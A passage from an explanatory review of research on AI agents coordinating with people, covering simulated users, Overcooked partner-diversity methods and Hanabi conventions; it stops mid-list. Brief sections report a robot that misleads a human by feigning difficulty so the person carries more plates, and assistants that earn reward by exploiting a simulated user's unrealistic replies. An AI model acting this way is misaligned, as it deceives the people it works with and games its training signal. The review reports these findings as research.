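Something similar happened with self-driving cars, although each car optimised only its own objective and had no shared reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) observed that cars became more aggressive as planners began to account for how other drivers would respond. Older planners predicted what people would do and kept clear of them. Newer ones could predict that a driver would brake in response to the car, so they would "cut people off, or inch forward at intersections to go first". In the paper's simulations, where the human driver reacts to the car but never tries to influence it, a selfish car merges into a small gap and makes the driver brake.

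Their remedy was to change the objective. They added a penalty proportional to

max(0, *C* − *C*₀),

where *C* is the cost to the human driver under the car's plan and *C*₀ is what it would have been in some fairer alternative, such as the car not being there. With a larger penalty the car left a bigger gap, and when the human was driving faster it merged behind. A better model of people had made the cars ruder, and courtesy had to come from the cost function.

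How a robot models a person can change its behavior even when its objective stays the same. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a robot and a human set a table, and each would rather the other carried the plates. In one version, the human starts out fairly sure that carrying plates is easy for the robot. If the robot models the human as someone who expects tricks, it carries all four plates. If it models the human as someone who takes its actions at face value, it brings one plate and stops, which suggests that carrying is hard for it, and the human brings two more. This trick raises the robot's payoff from 2.4 to 2.8 and lowers the human's from 4 to 2, and it benefits the robot only because their interests differ.

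Language models that play users tend to be easy partners as well. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and tended to give all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried another approach, whereas people pushed back. In the asking example, if the user opens by saying "I want B", a question would only lose the agent 1 point. An agent trained only with such users would have no reason to learn to ask. With a user who didn't volunteer the goal, it might guess A and average 2 points instead of 9.

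Zhou and colleagues tested agents without training them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the AI judges that supplied the reward. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Training with it raised the assistant's score with that same simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. However, real people doing writing tasks preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

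Another copy practised with a simulated user that the researchers had fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time. This modest gain reflects which replies people liked better, not whether their writing improved. Still, the two trained copies differed only in their simulated user, so the comparison is unusually clean evidence that the choice of training partner matters.

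A more realistic partner still has errors, and an agent trained on reward tends to find them, as happened with the bridge clone. The 2022 paper on human-regularised search warns that a best response can pick up odd actions that happen to make its simulated partner play slightly better but might not help a person. Suh and colleagues expect the same problem in conversation. As the assistant changes, it can steer the conversation towards subjects and situations the recordings never covered, where the cloned user's replies become unrealistic. The assistant can then earn reward by exploiting those replies.

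### Why the partner is usually a model

Practising with real people would avoid these errors, but it is slow. A hundred thousand five-minute games would take one person about four years of full-time work, whereas a program can play them in parallel. The agent also performs badly early in training, which is tedious for a partner in a cooking game and can endanger other drivers on a motorway. A company with millions of users could gather reactions much faster, but the easiest reaction to gather is approval, and rewarding an agent for approval is different from rewarding it for the outcome.

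So developers build a stand-in for people, and the most convincing stand-ins are trained by imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several in Minecraft. After ten minutes of building alone, people had completed 80% of the house on average. Simulated builders trained purely on reward completed nearly all of it but predicted people's actions poorly. The best clone, a model trained to imitate people, predicted their actions well but completed only 41% of the house, apparently because its small mistakes accumulated. Adding planning to the clone raised this to 75%, and the researchers chose a builder of this kind to train their assistant. In practice, supporters of interaction also depend on imitation, because they copy people to make the partner and then train the agent on the outcome of interacting with it.

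Simulated users cloned from real ones have weaknesses as well as strengths. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained on real users' messages simulate users better than assistant models that are only told to act like them. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, that paper's simulator, UserLM-8B, resembled people less than a general-purpose model of similar size did, scoring 62.0 out of 100 against 69.5. (The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.) This is most likely because UserLM-8B learned from open-ended chats, while a simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions about a particular order or flight. Suh and colleagues expect their own cloned user to struggle with such tasks for the same reason.

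Two methods could help keep a cloned user realistic. The first is to start each practice conversation from a real one and simulate only the next few turns, which leaves less room for errors to build up. But the benefit of a clarifying question may appear only several turns later, so an assistant trained on conversations that end sooner may not learn to ask it. The second is to have people talk to the improved assistant from time to time and retrain the cloned user on what they say. This applies DAgger's remedy to the cloned user, but it brings back some of the cost of collecting human data that simulation was meant to avoid.

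## Adapting to a partner: do the training partners have to be human?

Supporters of imitation and supporters of interaction both want human behaviour in training, either for the agent to copy or as the basis for a practice partner. On a third view, an agent learns to adapt by practising with many different partners, none of which needs to resemble a person. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) defend this view in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using an agent that had never encountered human play before it played a cooking game with people.

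The hypothetical corridor, where 60% of people always pass on the left and the rest always on the right, shows how this could work. If an agent practises with a memoryless clone of these people, the clone's last choice doesn't help it predict the next one, so it learns to go left every time and clashes with the other 40%. If the agent instead has a memory and practises with a crowd of artificial partners, half of whom always go left and half always right, it learns to repeat its partner's last choice. It can then pass anyone after one meeting, even though the proportions differ from those among people, because each partner it practised with was consistent.

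The crowd of artificial partners would be less useful if some people stopped and waited for the other person to choose but no artificial partner ever did. The third view therefore depends on whether artificial partners can reproduce the range of ways people behave. Researchers have tested this mainly in Overcooked, with agents that nearly all learned from reward, so the results are more relevant to choosing a training partner than to choosing between copying and reward.

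### One human clone as the partner

In Carroll and colleagues' version of the game, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. A test game lasts 400 steps.

The five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they must agree on a direction around the loop. Asymmetric Advantages gives one cook a short walk to the ingredients and the other a short walk to the serving counter. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit each cook can carry onions around a long loop, but passing them across the central counter is quicker.

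One agent learned by self-play and another by playing with a clone of human players. The second agent also began in self-play, but the clone gradually replaced the copy of itself as its partner. The self-play agent did very well with its own copy, but when paired with a human proxy, a second model of human players, it struggled to do as well as the clone did. The clone-trained agent generally did better with the proxy than either of them. It still did worse than an agent that had practised with the proxy itself, because the clone and the proxy differed.

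When paired with 60 real people, the clone-trained agent again beat the self-play agent overall, and also beat an agent from a small population that had trained together. It was ahead in three kitchens, and in the others it roughly matched the better of its two rivals. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the counter by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, so people could learn the route and keep clear of it.

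Carroll and colleagues did not test the plain clone with people, so they did not directly compare a copying agent with a rewarded one when the partner was human. They inferred, plausibly, that the clone would have done worse than the clone-trained agent, because in some kitchens that agent paired with a person outscored two people playing together, and a clone rarely outperforms the people it copies.

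The researchers also described the agents' behavior, though they called these observations speculative. In the ring, a self-play agent usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction during a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The clone-trained agent sometimes gave way. When carrying a dish to collect soup, it kept to the shorter route even if a person was there, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

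In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait there for its human partner to collect the soup while the partner was filling the other pot. The clone-trained agent used both pots. But in one of the two starting positions, its training went badly and it left most of the hard work to its partner, so practising with a human model does not by itself make an agent do its share.

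Carroll and colleagues could not rule out that the clone helped because it was erratic rather than because it played like a human. They thought the population-trained agent's poor results counted against this explanation, but Strouse and colleagues point out that the population had only three members, which may have been too few to stay varied. The results by kitchen give some support to the idea that playing like a human mattered. The clone-trained agent gained least in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of people. If the clone helped only by being erratic, it should have helped there too. This evidence is weak, though, because a clone that plays badly also gives an agent less useful practice.

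### Many artificial partners

Strouse and colleagues tested the rival explanation more thoroughly with an algorithm they called Fictitious Co-Play. It has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random starting values.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained agent, the version that scored closest to half its final score, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they stop learning.
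4. Train a new agent, drawing one of the 96 at random as its partner for each game.

The new agent is a best response to the whole collection. If *J*(πᵢ, π) is the joint return of partner *i* and the new agent, training maximises

(1/96) Σᵢ *J*(πᵢ, π).

Agents that start from different random values tend to settle on different habits, such as which way to walk around a ring, but agents that learn together as a population on a shared task tend to become alike. The three versions of each agent differ in skill. They are frozen, so only the new agent adapts.

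The other agents in the study used the same learning algorithm and network and differed only in their training partners. One trained by self-play, one belonged to a population of 32 that learned together, and one trained with a human clone. The Fictitious Co-Play agent outperformed all three when paired with a human proxy, even though the clone-trained agent had practised with a very similar program.

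Removing the two less skilled versions of each partner cut the average from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7. In games with untrained partners, it fell from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of partners mattered much less. Training with four partners in three versions each gave an average of 8.4 soups, far more than training with 32 finished partners, and going from 32 to 128 partners raised the average only from 10.6 to 10.8. Varying the partners' network designs added nothing when the less skilled versions were included, though it helped somewhat without them.

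The less skilled versions probably helped because people spent much of the game standing still. Fully trained self-play partners rarely stand still, so an agent that practises only with them gets little experience of working around someone who has stopped. Untrained partners and human clones both provide that experience. This makes Carroll and colleagues' rival explanation more credible, since the clone may have been useful partly because it was slow and clumsy.

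The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups overall and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. People also preferred it to the clone-trained agent, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the population that had learned together, although the two delivered similar numbers of soups. The clone-trained agent may therefore have learned something from the human model that the score did not measure.

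Two measures of behaviour were consistent with the scores. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other agent, which suggests that its partner blocked it less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used its preferred pot about 55% of the time, close to the 57% for people. All the other agents, including the clone-trained one, strongly favoured one pot. But Carroll and colleagues observed their clone-trained agent using both, so training with a human clone doesn't reliably teach an agent to use both pots.

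The study shows that agents can learn to work with people in this game without human data, but not that human data has no value, because it compared 96 varied partners with a single clone. That clone was also trained on less data than Carroll and colleagues' clone, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to make the proxy. They reported, though, that their clones performed about as well as the earlier ones. They also suggested combining human-like partners with varied ones.

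### Human data in a harder kitchen

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combined the two. Their method, GAMMA, trains a model that can generate new partners instead of drawing from a fixed list. It learns from recorded games, whether the players were people or programs. One part of the model summarises a player's style in a short list of numbers, *z*, and another predicts that player's next action from *z* and the game so far. Training maximises

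E[Σₜ ln *p*(*a*ₜ | *z*, *h*ₜ)] − β · KL(*q*(*z* | τ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)),

where τ is a recorded game, *h*ₜ is the player's history up to step *t*, and *q* is the model's estimate of the style in that game. The first term is the usual cloning objective with the player's style as an extra input. The second keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw of *z* produces a plausible player. The agent then learns from reward with a newly drawn partner in every game. Some of these partners fall between the recorded players in style.

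A small set of human games can shift the mix of partners. The researchers averaged the values of *z* for those games and drew new partners from around that average. They also trained the generator a little further on those games.

In the human study, 80 people played in Counter Circuit and in a harder version of it with tomatoes as well as onions. Adding the wrong ingredient there could ruin a soup. Besides Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers used two other ways of making artificial partners. Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP) rewards each partner for acting differently from the rest of its population. CoMeDi trains partners whose habits fit badly with one another's. The average scores with people were:

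| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 34 |
| Generated from Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 27 |
| Generated from CoMeDi | 72 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 64 |
| Generated from MEP | 81 | 88 |
| One human clone | 54 | 85 |
| Generated from human games | 60 | 78 |
| Generated from MEP and shifted towards human games | 91 | 93 |

In the harder kitchen, training with one human clone beat the best of the plain artificial populations by 85 to 64, but in Counter Circuit it lost by 54 to 76. Human data may have mattered more in the harder kitchen because there were more ways to cook, and the artificial partners could miss some that people used. CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, so an agent trained with them had no practice with people who did. CoMeDi's safeguard against partners who sabotage the game discouraged having both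 onion cooks and tomato cooks in the population, because they can ruin each other's soup beyond repair.

However, the human clone's advantage disappeared when the generator was added to MEP. The resulting agent used no human data and scored 88 in the harder kitchen, about the same as the clone-trained agent's 85. Shifting the generated partners towards human games raised the score only to 93, not significantly better than the clone-trained agent's (*p* = 0.43). In Counter Circuit the shift raised the score more, from 81 to 91. Human data seems to have helped most where the artificial partners didn't cover some of the ways people play.

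A small amount of human data can also do harm. In an earlier round of tests, the researchers retrained the whole generator on the human games, and the resulting agent scored 34 in the harder kitchen, compared with 104 when they retrained only the part that predicts actions. They attributed the lower score to overfitting on too few games and later fixed the problem by keeping the retrained generator closer to the original.

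Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in Liang and colleagues' study than in Strouse and colleagues' study. Liang and colleagues used 24 partners, three versions of each of 8 agents, instead of 96. That probably explains only part of the difference, because in the earlier study 8 agents had done nearly as well as 32 with the human proxy. The two groups also used different learning algorithms. Researchers in these studies have tended to test rival methods in reduced form. Carroll and colleagues' population had three members, and Strouse and colleagues' clone had few games to copy. The rankings may partly reflect how much effort went into each method.

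People's ratings did not always follow the scores either. In the harder kitchen, the agent trained with partners generated from human games scored slightly lower than the one trained with a single clone, but people rated it higher. One participant said they put onions on the counter to save time and noticed an agent begin to do the same. That agent had trained with partners generated from the Fictitious Co-Play population, so it could respond to a human shortcut without having trained on any human data.

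### What kind of variety helps

More recent work focuses on what kind of variety training partners should have. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training the same kind of partner from different random starts can miss many ways of coordinating. In their example task, four agents must each reach a different destination, and any of the 24 possible assignments works if everyone follows it. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from separate training runs.

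Kang and colleagues create variety by making some situations costly for the practice partners, such as standing in a particular spot. If *s* is the situation a partner has just reached and *b* is the one it should avoid, its reward becomes

*r* − α / (‖*s* − *b*‖ + ε),

where *r* is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner then has to find another way to finish the task. The main agent practises with many such partners and with copies of itself, but it receives only the ordinary reward. In the four-destination task it scored 957 with agents from separate runs.

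The choice of *b* matters because a partner that avoids the dish dispenser can hardly cook, and practising with it teaches the main agent little about teamwork. The algorithm therefore gradually stops choosing situations that would greatly reduce the score if avoided. In Counter Circuit, the main agent scored 168 with separately trained partners. Its score fell to 119 when the algorithm chose all situations equally often, and to 38 when training included none of these detour-taking partners.

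Training can also vary the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. In 2025 Jha and colleagues reported that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens did produce agents that worked well with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They trained six partners across many kitchens, kept three versions of each, and then trained a new agent with them, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which required it to anticipate its partner's move.

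In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, varied environments alone were not enough. With new goal locations and unfamiliar partners, the agent trained only by self-play across environments scored about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners. The self-play agent had still developed habits that depended on its partner sharing them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the combined method with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent had trained in neither, while most of the agents it was compared with had trained specifically for the kitchen where they were tested. It still had the highest average score in both. This is better evidence of a general social disposition than success in a familiar kitchen, because the agent's way of working carried over to new people and a new layout at once.

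The researchers also measured how differently each method's practice partners acted in the same situations. Zhang and colleagues' partners scored 0.30, Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31, and CoMeDi's 0.43, yet the agent trained with CoMeDi's partners did worse with people. How much practice partners differ is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will adapt. It matters more whether learning to handle those differences also helps the agent with people.

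Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that variety among practice partners is not enough when a team must complete several steps before it earns any reward. The practice partners may then never discover good teamwork, so an agent that trains with them cannot learn it. Their method gives practice partners a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to change the kitchen a lot soon afterwards. For example, one cook might put an onion where another can pick it up. The final agent also earns a bonus when the game starts to resemble the play of the best practice teams, so it learns to lead its partners towards good teamwork as well as adjust to them.

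In their human study, 10 people played alone with an agent and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. With one person and one agent, the new method was significantly better in a kitchen that required a long chain of steps, scoring 251 against 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. With three cooks, it was significantly better in a version of Forced Coordination, scoring 479 against 435 and 423. Its advantage in the other kitchens was not significant. People trusted the agents less than they trusted their human teammates. The game waited for every player before each step, so the study did not test whether the agent could adjust to a slow partner.

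These three studies compare methods of making artificial partners. None of their human tests includes an agent that practised with a human clone, so they do not establish whether human data would have improved the best new agents. But they show that artificial partners have become more useful since Strouse and colleagues' study, so any agent trained on human data would now have to meet a higher standard.

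### Measuring adaptation directly

The newer studies also measure more than the number of soups delivered. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play with agents from seven methods in all five kitchens. They counted collisions, in which one player blocked the other's movement, per soup delivered, and asked people how well they and the agent had coordinated. Their agent had the fewest collisions per delivery, the highest ratings, and the best score in every kitchen. Zhang and colleagues asked people whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it had often got in their way, and their agent did best on both.

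Collisions per delivery depends partly on the score. If two teams each collide ten times, but one delivers five soups and the other delivers ten, the first has twice the rate. Like the score, the rate does not indicate who gave way. Neither collisions nor these ratings measure how the pair divided the work, so they cannot identify an agent like the one in Carroll and colleagues' study, which left the hard jobs to its partner.

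Zhang and colleagues went further and tested whether their agent acted differently in the same situation when it had a different partner. They paired it with artificial partners at an early, middle or late stage of training. For each situation *s* that came up often with all three, they calculated

*I* = (1/3) Σ_z KL(π(*a* | *s*, *z*) ‖ π̄(*a* | *s*)),

where *z* is now the partner's stage of training, π(*a* | *s*, *z*) is how often the agent took action *a* with that kind of partner, and π̄ is the average over the three. If the agent treats all its partners alike, *I* is zero. If it always chooses a different action for each kind, *I* reaches its maximum of ln 3, or about 1.1. The average was above what chance would produce for every agent in every kitchen.

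In one example from the ring, one pot needed one more onion to be full and a nearer pot needed two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to bring the next one. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the fuller pot and make sure that at least one soup started cooking. A total score could not have shown this difference. It must come from the agent's memory of how its partner had behaved, because the situation was otherwise the same.

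This test used only artificial partners. When the agent played with people, its internal estimate of its partner's skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. It also predicted their movements better than chance. Neither result shows that the agent changed its behaviour to suit a particular person, although people's ratings suggest they felt it did.

Better imitation might make some of this reward-based practice unnecessary. MIMIC, Trivedi and colleagues' clone that acts on short descriptions of a strategy, scored 152 with a human proxy in Cramped Room, compared with 116 for a plain clone with the same type of network. In Asymmetric Advantages, MIMIC scored 228 and the plain clone scored 216. A designer can also steer MIMIC by writing the first description, but the researchers tested this on a robot arm that pushes a box, not in the cooking game. Following a designer's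 instruction is also different from adjusting after watching a partner.

Trivedi and colleagues did not compare MIMIC with an agent trained on reward, so it is unclear whether steerable imitation narrows the gap. None of the Overcooked studies described here tested even a plain clone with people. A direct test would have the same people cook with a plain clone, a steerable clone and a reward-trained agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) attribute slow progress on such controlled experiments to a lack of accessible software. They released tools that turn a training simulation into a browser game for people and agents, and that handle matchmaking, surveys and data collection.

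## Conventions: taking over existing ones and forming new ones

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Drivers in England keep left because everyone else does, and keeping right would work equally well if everyone did that. An Overcooked player who blocks a partner can see the problem and step aside, but conventions depend on expectations that nobody can see. The paper therefore tells conventions apart by swapping partners. Two pairs of cooks have different conventions if their scores collapse when they exchange members. If the pairs divide the work in the same way and only walk different routes, they score as well as before, so the routes don't count as different conventions.

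An agent may need to adopt a community's existing convention, as a French driver does by driving on the left in England. It may also need to form a new one with a particular partner. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a first-time visitor to meet "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", and on the second visit just says "on the patio".

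Imitation should be good at adopting a community's existing conventions, because recordings of its people contain them. Learning from interaction should work better for conventions that two partners have yet to invent, since no recording can contain those. Experiments only partly support each of these expectations.

### Why a Hanabi hint means more than it says

Most of the evidence on adopting conventions comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in every colour, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared tokens to give a hint by pointing out every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a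 token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the usual scoring a team that loses all three gets zero.

Suppose a player learns from a hint at the start of the game that one of their cards is red. Leaving aside the cards in view, three of the ten red cards are 1s, so playing it immediately would fail 70% of the time. If both players expect colour hints to point out playable cards, a hint with the same literal content makes the play safe.

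Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how far play departs from this literal content. For each card played, they calculated *p*ᵢ, the probability that it would fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards. With *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded, the convention gap over *N* plays is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

If a partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, the gap approaches zero over many games. A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap. In games between people on the website hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. The cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, while the cards that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time.

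People also bring these expectations to games with machines. The same researchers analysed people's games with three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints based on what they wanted the person to do, while the third, called Outer, gave informative hints without such reasoning. Taking the hints literally, the cards people played were about equally risky with all three agents, at 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of people's plays failed with Outer, compared with as few as 14.4% with the other agents, apparently because people read intentions into Outer's hints that were not there.

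### Scores with human proxies

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can adopt the conventions of the hanab.live community. Its players follow the H-Group conventions, a written collection of techniques that they learn and combine. The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and released 1,858 of them for training agents. They used the full collection to build two human proxies. Each agent being tested normally played 1,000 games with these proxies.

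A separate test asked the agents to predict real players' moves in games they had not seen. The prediction loss is the same logarithmic loss used in cloning, so a lower number is better. The two-player results were:

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Human-regularised learning | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
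| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone of the full collection | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 |

Among the agents limited to the released games, the clone predicted people's play best but cooperated worst. At least half of its games scored zero. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns, and the team's score drops to zero after three failed plays, so occasional errors that hardly affect the prediction loss can ruin the score.

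The agent trained as a best response to a clone predicted moves poorly but was a good partner. Its loss was probably high partly because agents trained on reward tend to put nearly all their probability on one move, even when others are sensible, and the loss penalizes that overconfidence.

Agents trained using the same 1,858 games scored very differently depending on how they used them. A clone, which simply copied the play in those games, scored 2.12. An agent that practised with copies of itself while staying close to a clone scored 12.76, and one that practised with a clone as its partner scored 19.41. The comparison is imperfect because the first two agents' networks had a memory of earlier turns and the third's did not. Still, the large differences suggest that a clone too unreliable to play well can be useful as a training partner.

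Cloning worked much better with more data. Clones trained on the full collection averaged about 19 points when they played with copies of themselves. They had evidently learned workable conventions from human play, but they still scored zero in 11% and 18% of their games. The researchers then trained these clones further on reward while keeping them close to human play, which made their play more reliable. Zero-score games fell to 0.1% or less, and the average rose to nearly 23. In three-player Hanabi, for which there were fewer than half as many recordings, the clones had scored zero in 66% and 76% of games, and the same training cut this to 0.3% or less.

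This further training produced the human proxies. The challenge therefore measures how well an agent coordinates with programs made by cloning and human-regularised learning, and no people took part in its tests. The two-player proxies resemble the community in several ways. Their most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, the person's move was among their top four 95% of the time, and they gave hints about as often as people did. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that only games with people can properly validate the proxies.

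An agent can also read about a convention. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, a description of each situation and asked it to choose a move. It averaged 5.43 points over 100 two-player games. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions raised its average to 9.91, still a little below self-play. Newer models may do much better.

### Conventions an agent can work out without people

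Off-Belief Learning came second in the table without using any human games, which is surprising if conventions are arbitrary. This seems to be because some conventions are less arbitrary than others.

Self-play agents invent conventions that no outsider could guess. One pair might use a red hint to mean "play your oldest card" and a blue hint to mean "discard it", and another pair might do the reverse. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020 to prevent this. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are changes that leave the rules the same, such as renaming the colours. Training then maximises

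E_φ[*J*(π, φ(π))],

where *J* is the joint score and φ(π) is a copy of the agent that sees the game with a randomly chosen symmetry φ applied. A code based on particular colours fails when the partner's colours have different names, so the agent has to find a way of playing that doesn't depend on them.

This removes many private codes, but an agent can't learn from it which side of the road to drive on. Left and right are symmetric, so the choice depends only on the community's history. In the Hanabi challenge, Other-Play's median score was 19 but its average was only 13.91, so many games went well while others failed badly.

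Off-Belief Learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. The agent treats them as if some fixed policy π₀ had chosen them. If *z* is a possible arrangement of the hidden cards, the agent's belief after a history *h* is

*B*(*z* | *h*) ∝ P(*z*) · Πₜ π₀(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*),

where *a*ₜ is the action at turn *t* and *h*ₜ is what had happened before it. The agent then chooses actions on the assumption that future play will follow the policy it is learning.

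At level 1, π₀ acts at random. A random player is about equally likely to give a particular hint whether or not the card is playable, so the agent learns almost nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. At level 2, π₀ is the trained level-1 policy. If level-1 players hint playable cards more often than others, a level-2 agent will treat a hint as evidence that a card is playable. A level-3 agent interprets actions as if a level-2 player had taken them, and so on. Each level follows from the one before, so separate training runs are less likely to produce incompatible codes.

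*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared agents at these levels with people. The convention gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and most of the rise came from one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level-5 agents played a card right after a colour hint about it, the literal probability of failure was 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays failed. People use the same rule and had almost the same gap on such plays. Across all the conventions that people and agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

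The main exception was a convention that hanab.live players call the finesse. A player hints at one card to get the partner to play a different one, whose position in the hand the convention fixes. In the clearest cases, right after a colour hint about one card, a player played another card that no hint had touched. Based on the hints' literal content alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but 5.7% did. Level-5 agents rarely played in such situations, and when they did, they succeeded only slightly more often than expected from the hints' literal content. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that an agent may be unable to express such a hint if it interprets every past action as coming from a fixed policy.

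Fukushima and Puphal report that clones of human players kept the conventions people share with the agents but lost those specific to people. The finesse appears in the recordings, which should give imitation the advantage, but the clearest finesse plays made up only about 2% of the human plays they analysed, so a clone may have too few examples to learn the pattern. If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, agents that haven't learned the finesse are at less of a disadvantage with them than they would be with the people the proxies imitate.

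An agent's score is also a poor indicator of which conventions it uses. When the researchers stopped level-5 agents from playing cards immediately after a colour hint about them, the average score fell only from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents often made the same plays a turn later. Blocking eight groups of conventional plays one at a time produced drops that added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, because the agents could no longer use one in place of another. An agent could therefore lack a convention that its partners use, with little effect on its score.

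Off-Belief Learning may also suit some communities better than others. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports that methods without human data, including Off-Belief Learning, scored about 16 with a clone of players from another site, BoardGameArena, while agents trained with large amounts of human data scored about 23 with a similar clone. On hanab.live, the best response to a clone trained on the full collection of games also did better than Off-Belief Learning. Human games help an agent adopt a community's conventions if there are enough of them, but 1,858 games were too few for the methods in the challenge.

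### Improving on a clone without leaving its conventions

Training a clone further on reward can fix its mistakes but can also lead it away from the conventions it copied. Dizdarević and colleagues found that when clones were trained further through self-play without a penalty for straying, the resulting agents were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

Human-regularised learning adds that penalty. Let π_c be the fixed clone and π the agent in training. The version in the challenge minimises

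(1 − *w*) · *L*(π) + *w* · KL(π_c ‖ π),

where *L* is the usual reinforcement learning loss from self-play and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term is

KL(π_c ‖ π) = Σₐ π_c(*a* | *h*) · ln[π_c(*a* | *h*) / π(*a* | *h*)].

The penalty is zero if the agent gives each action the same probability as the clone does, and it grows quickly if the agent abandons something people often do. Suppose the clone chooses each of two moves half the time. If the agent chooses one of them 60% of the time, the penalty is about 0.02, and if it chooses that move 99% of the time, the penalty is about 1.6. The agent can therefore favour the better move with little penalty, as long as it doesn't nearly stop using the other.

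Jacob and colleagues proposed a related method, piKL, in 2022. It applies the same idea to search, in which an agent simulates the consequences of each action before choosing. If *Q*(*h*, *a*) is the estimated total reward after action *a*, piKL chooses actions with probability

P(*a*) ∝ π_c(*a* | *h*) · exp[*Q*(*h*, *a*) / λ].

A large λ keeps the agent close to the clone, and a small one lets it follow the estimated reward. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth one point more. With λ = 10, piKL chooses B 11% of the time. With λ = 1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.2, 94%. If two moves are about equally good, it prefers the one people usually make, which is what a partner is likely to expect. (Researchers have also used human-regularised methods in the strategy game Diplomacy, and the simulated builder in the Minecraft study combined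 cloning and planning in a similar way.)

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* used piKL at three stages:

1. The researchers cloned players from about 235,000 BoardGameArena games. They then used piKL with several values of λ to generate games at different skill levels, and trained a new human model on those games.
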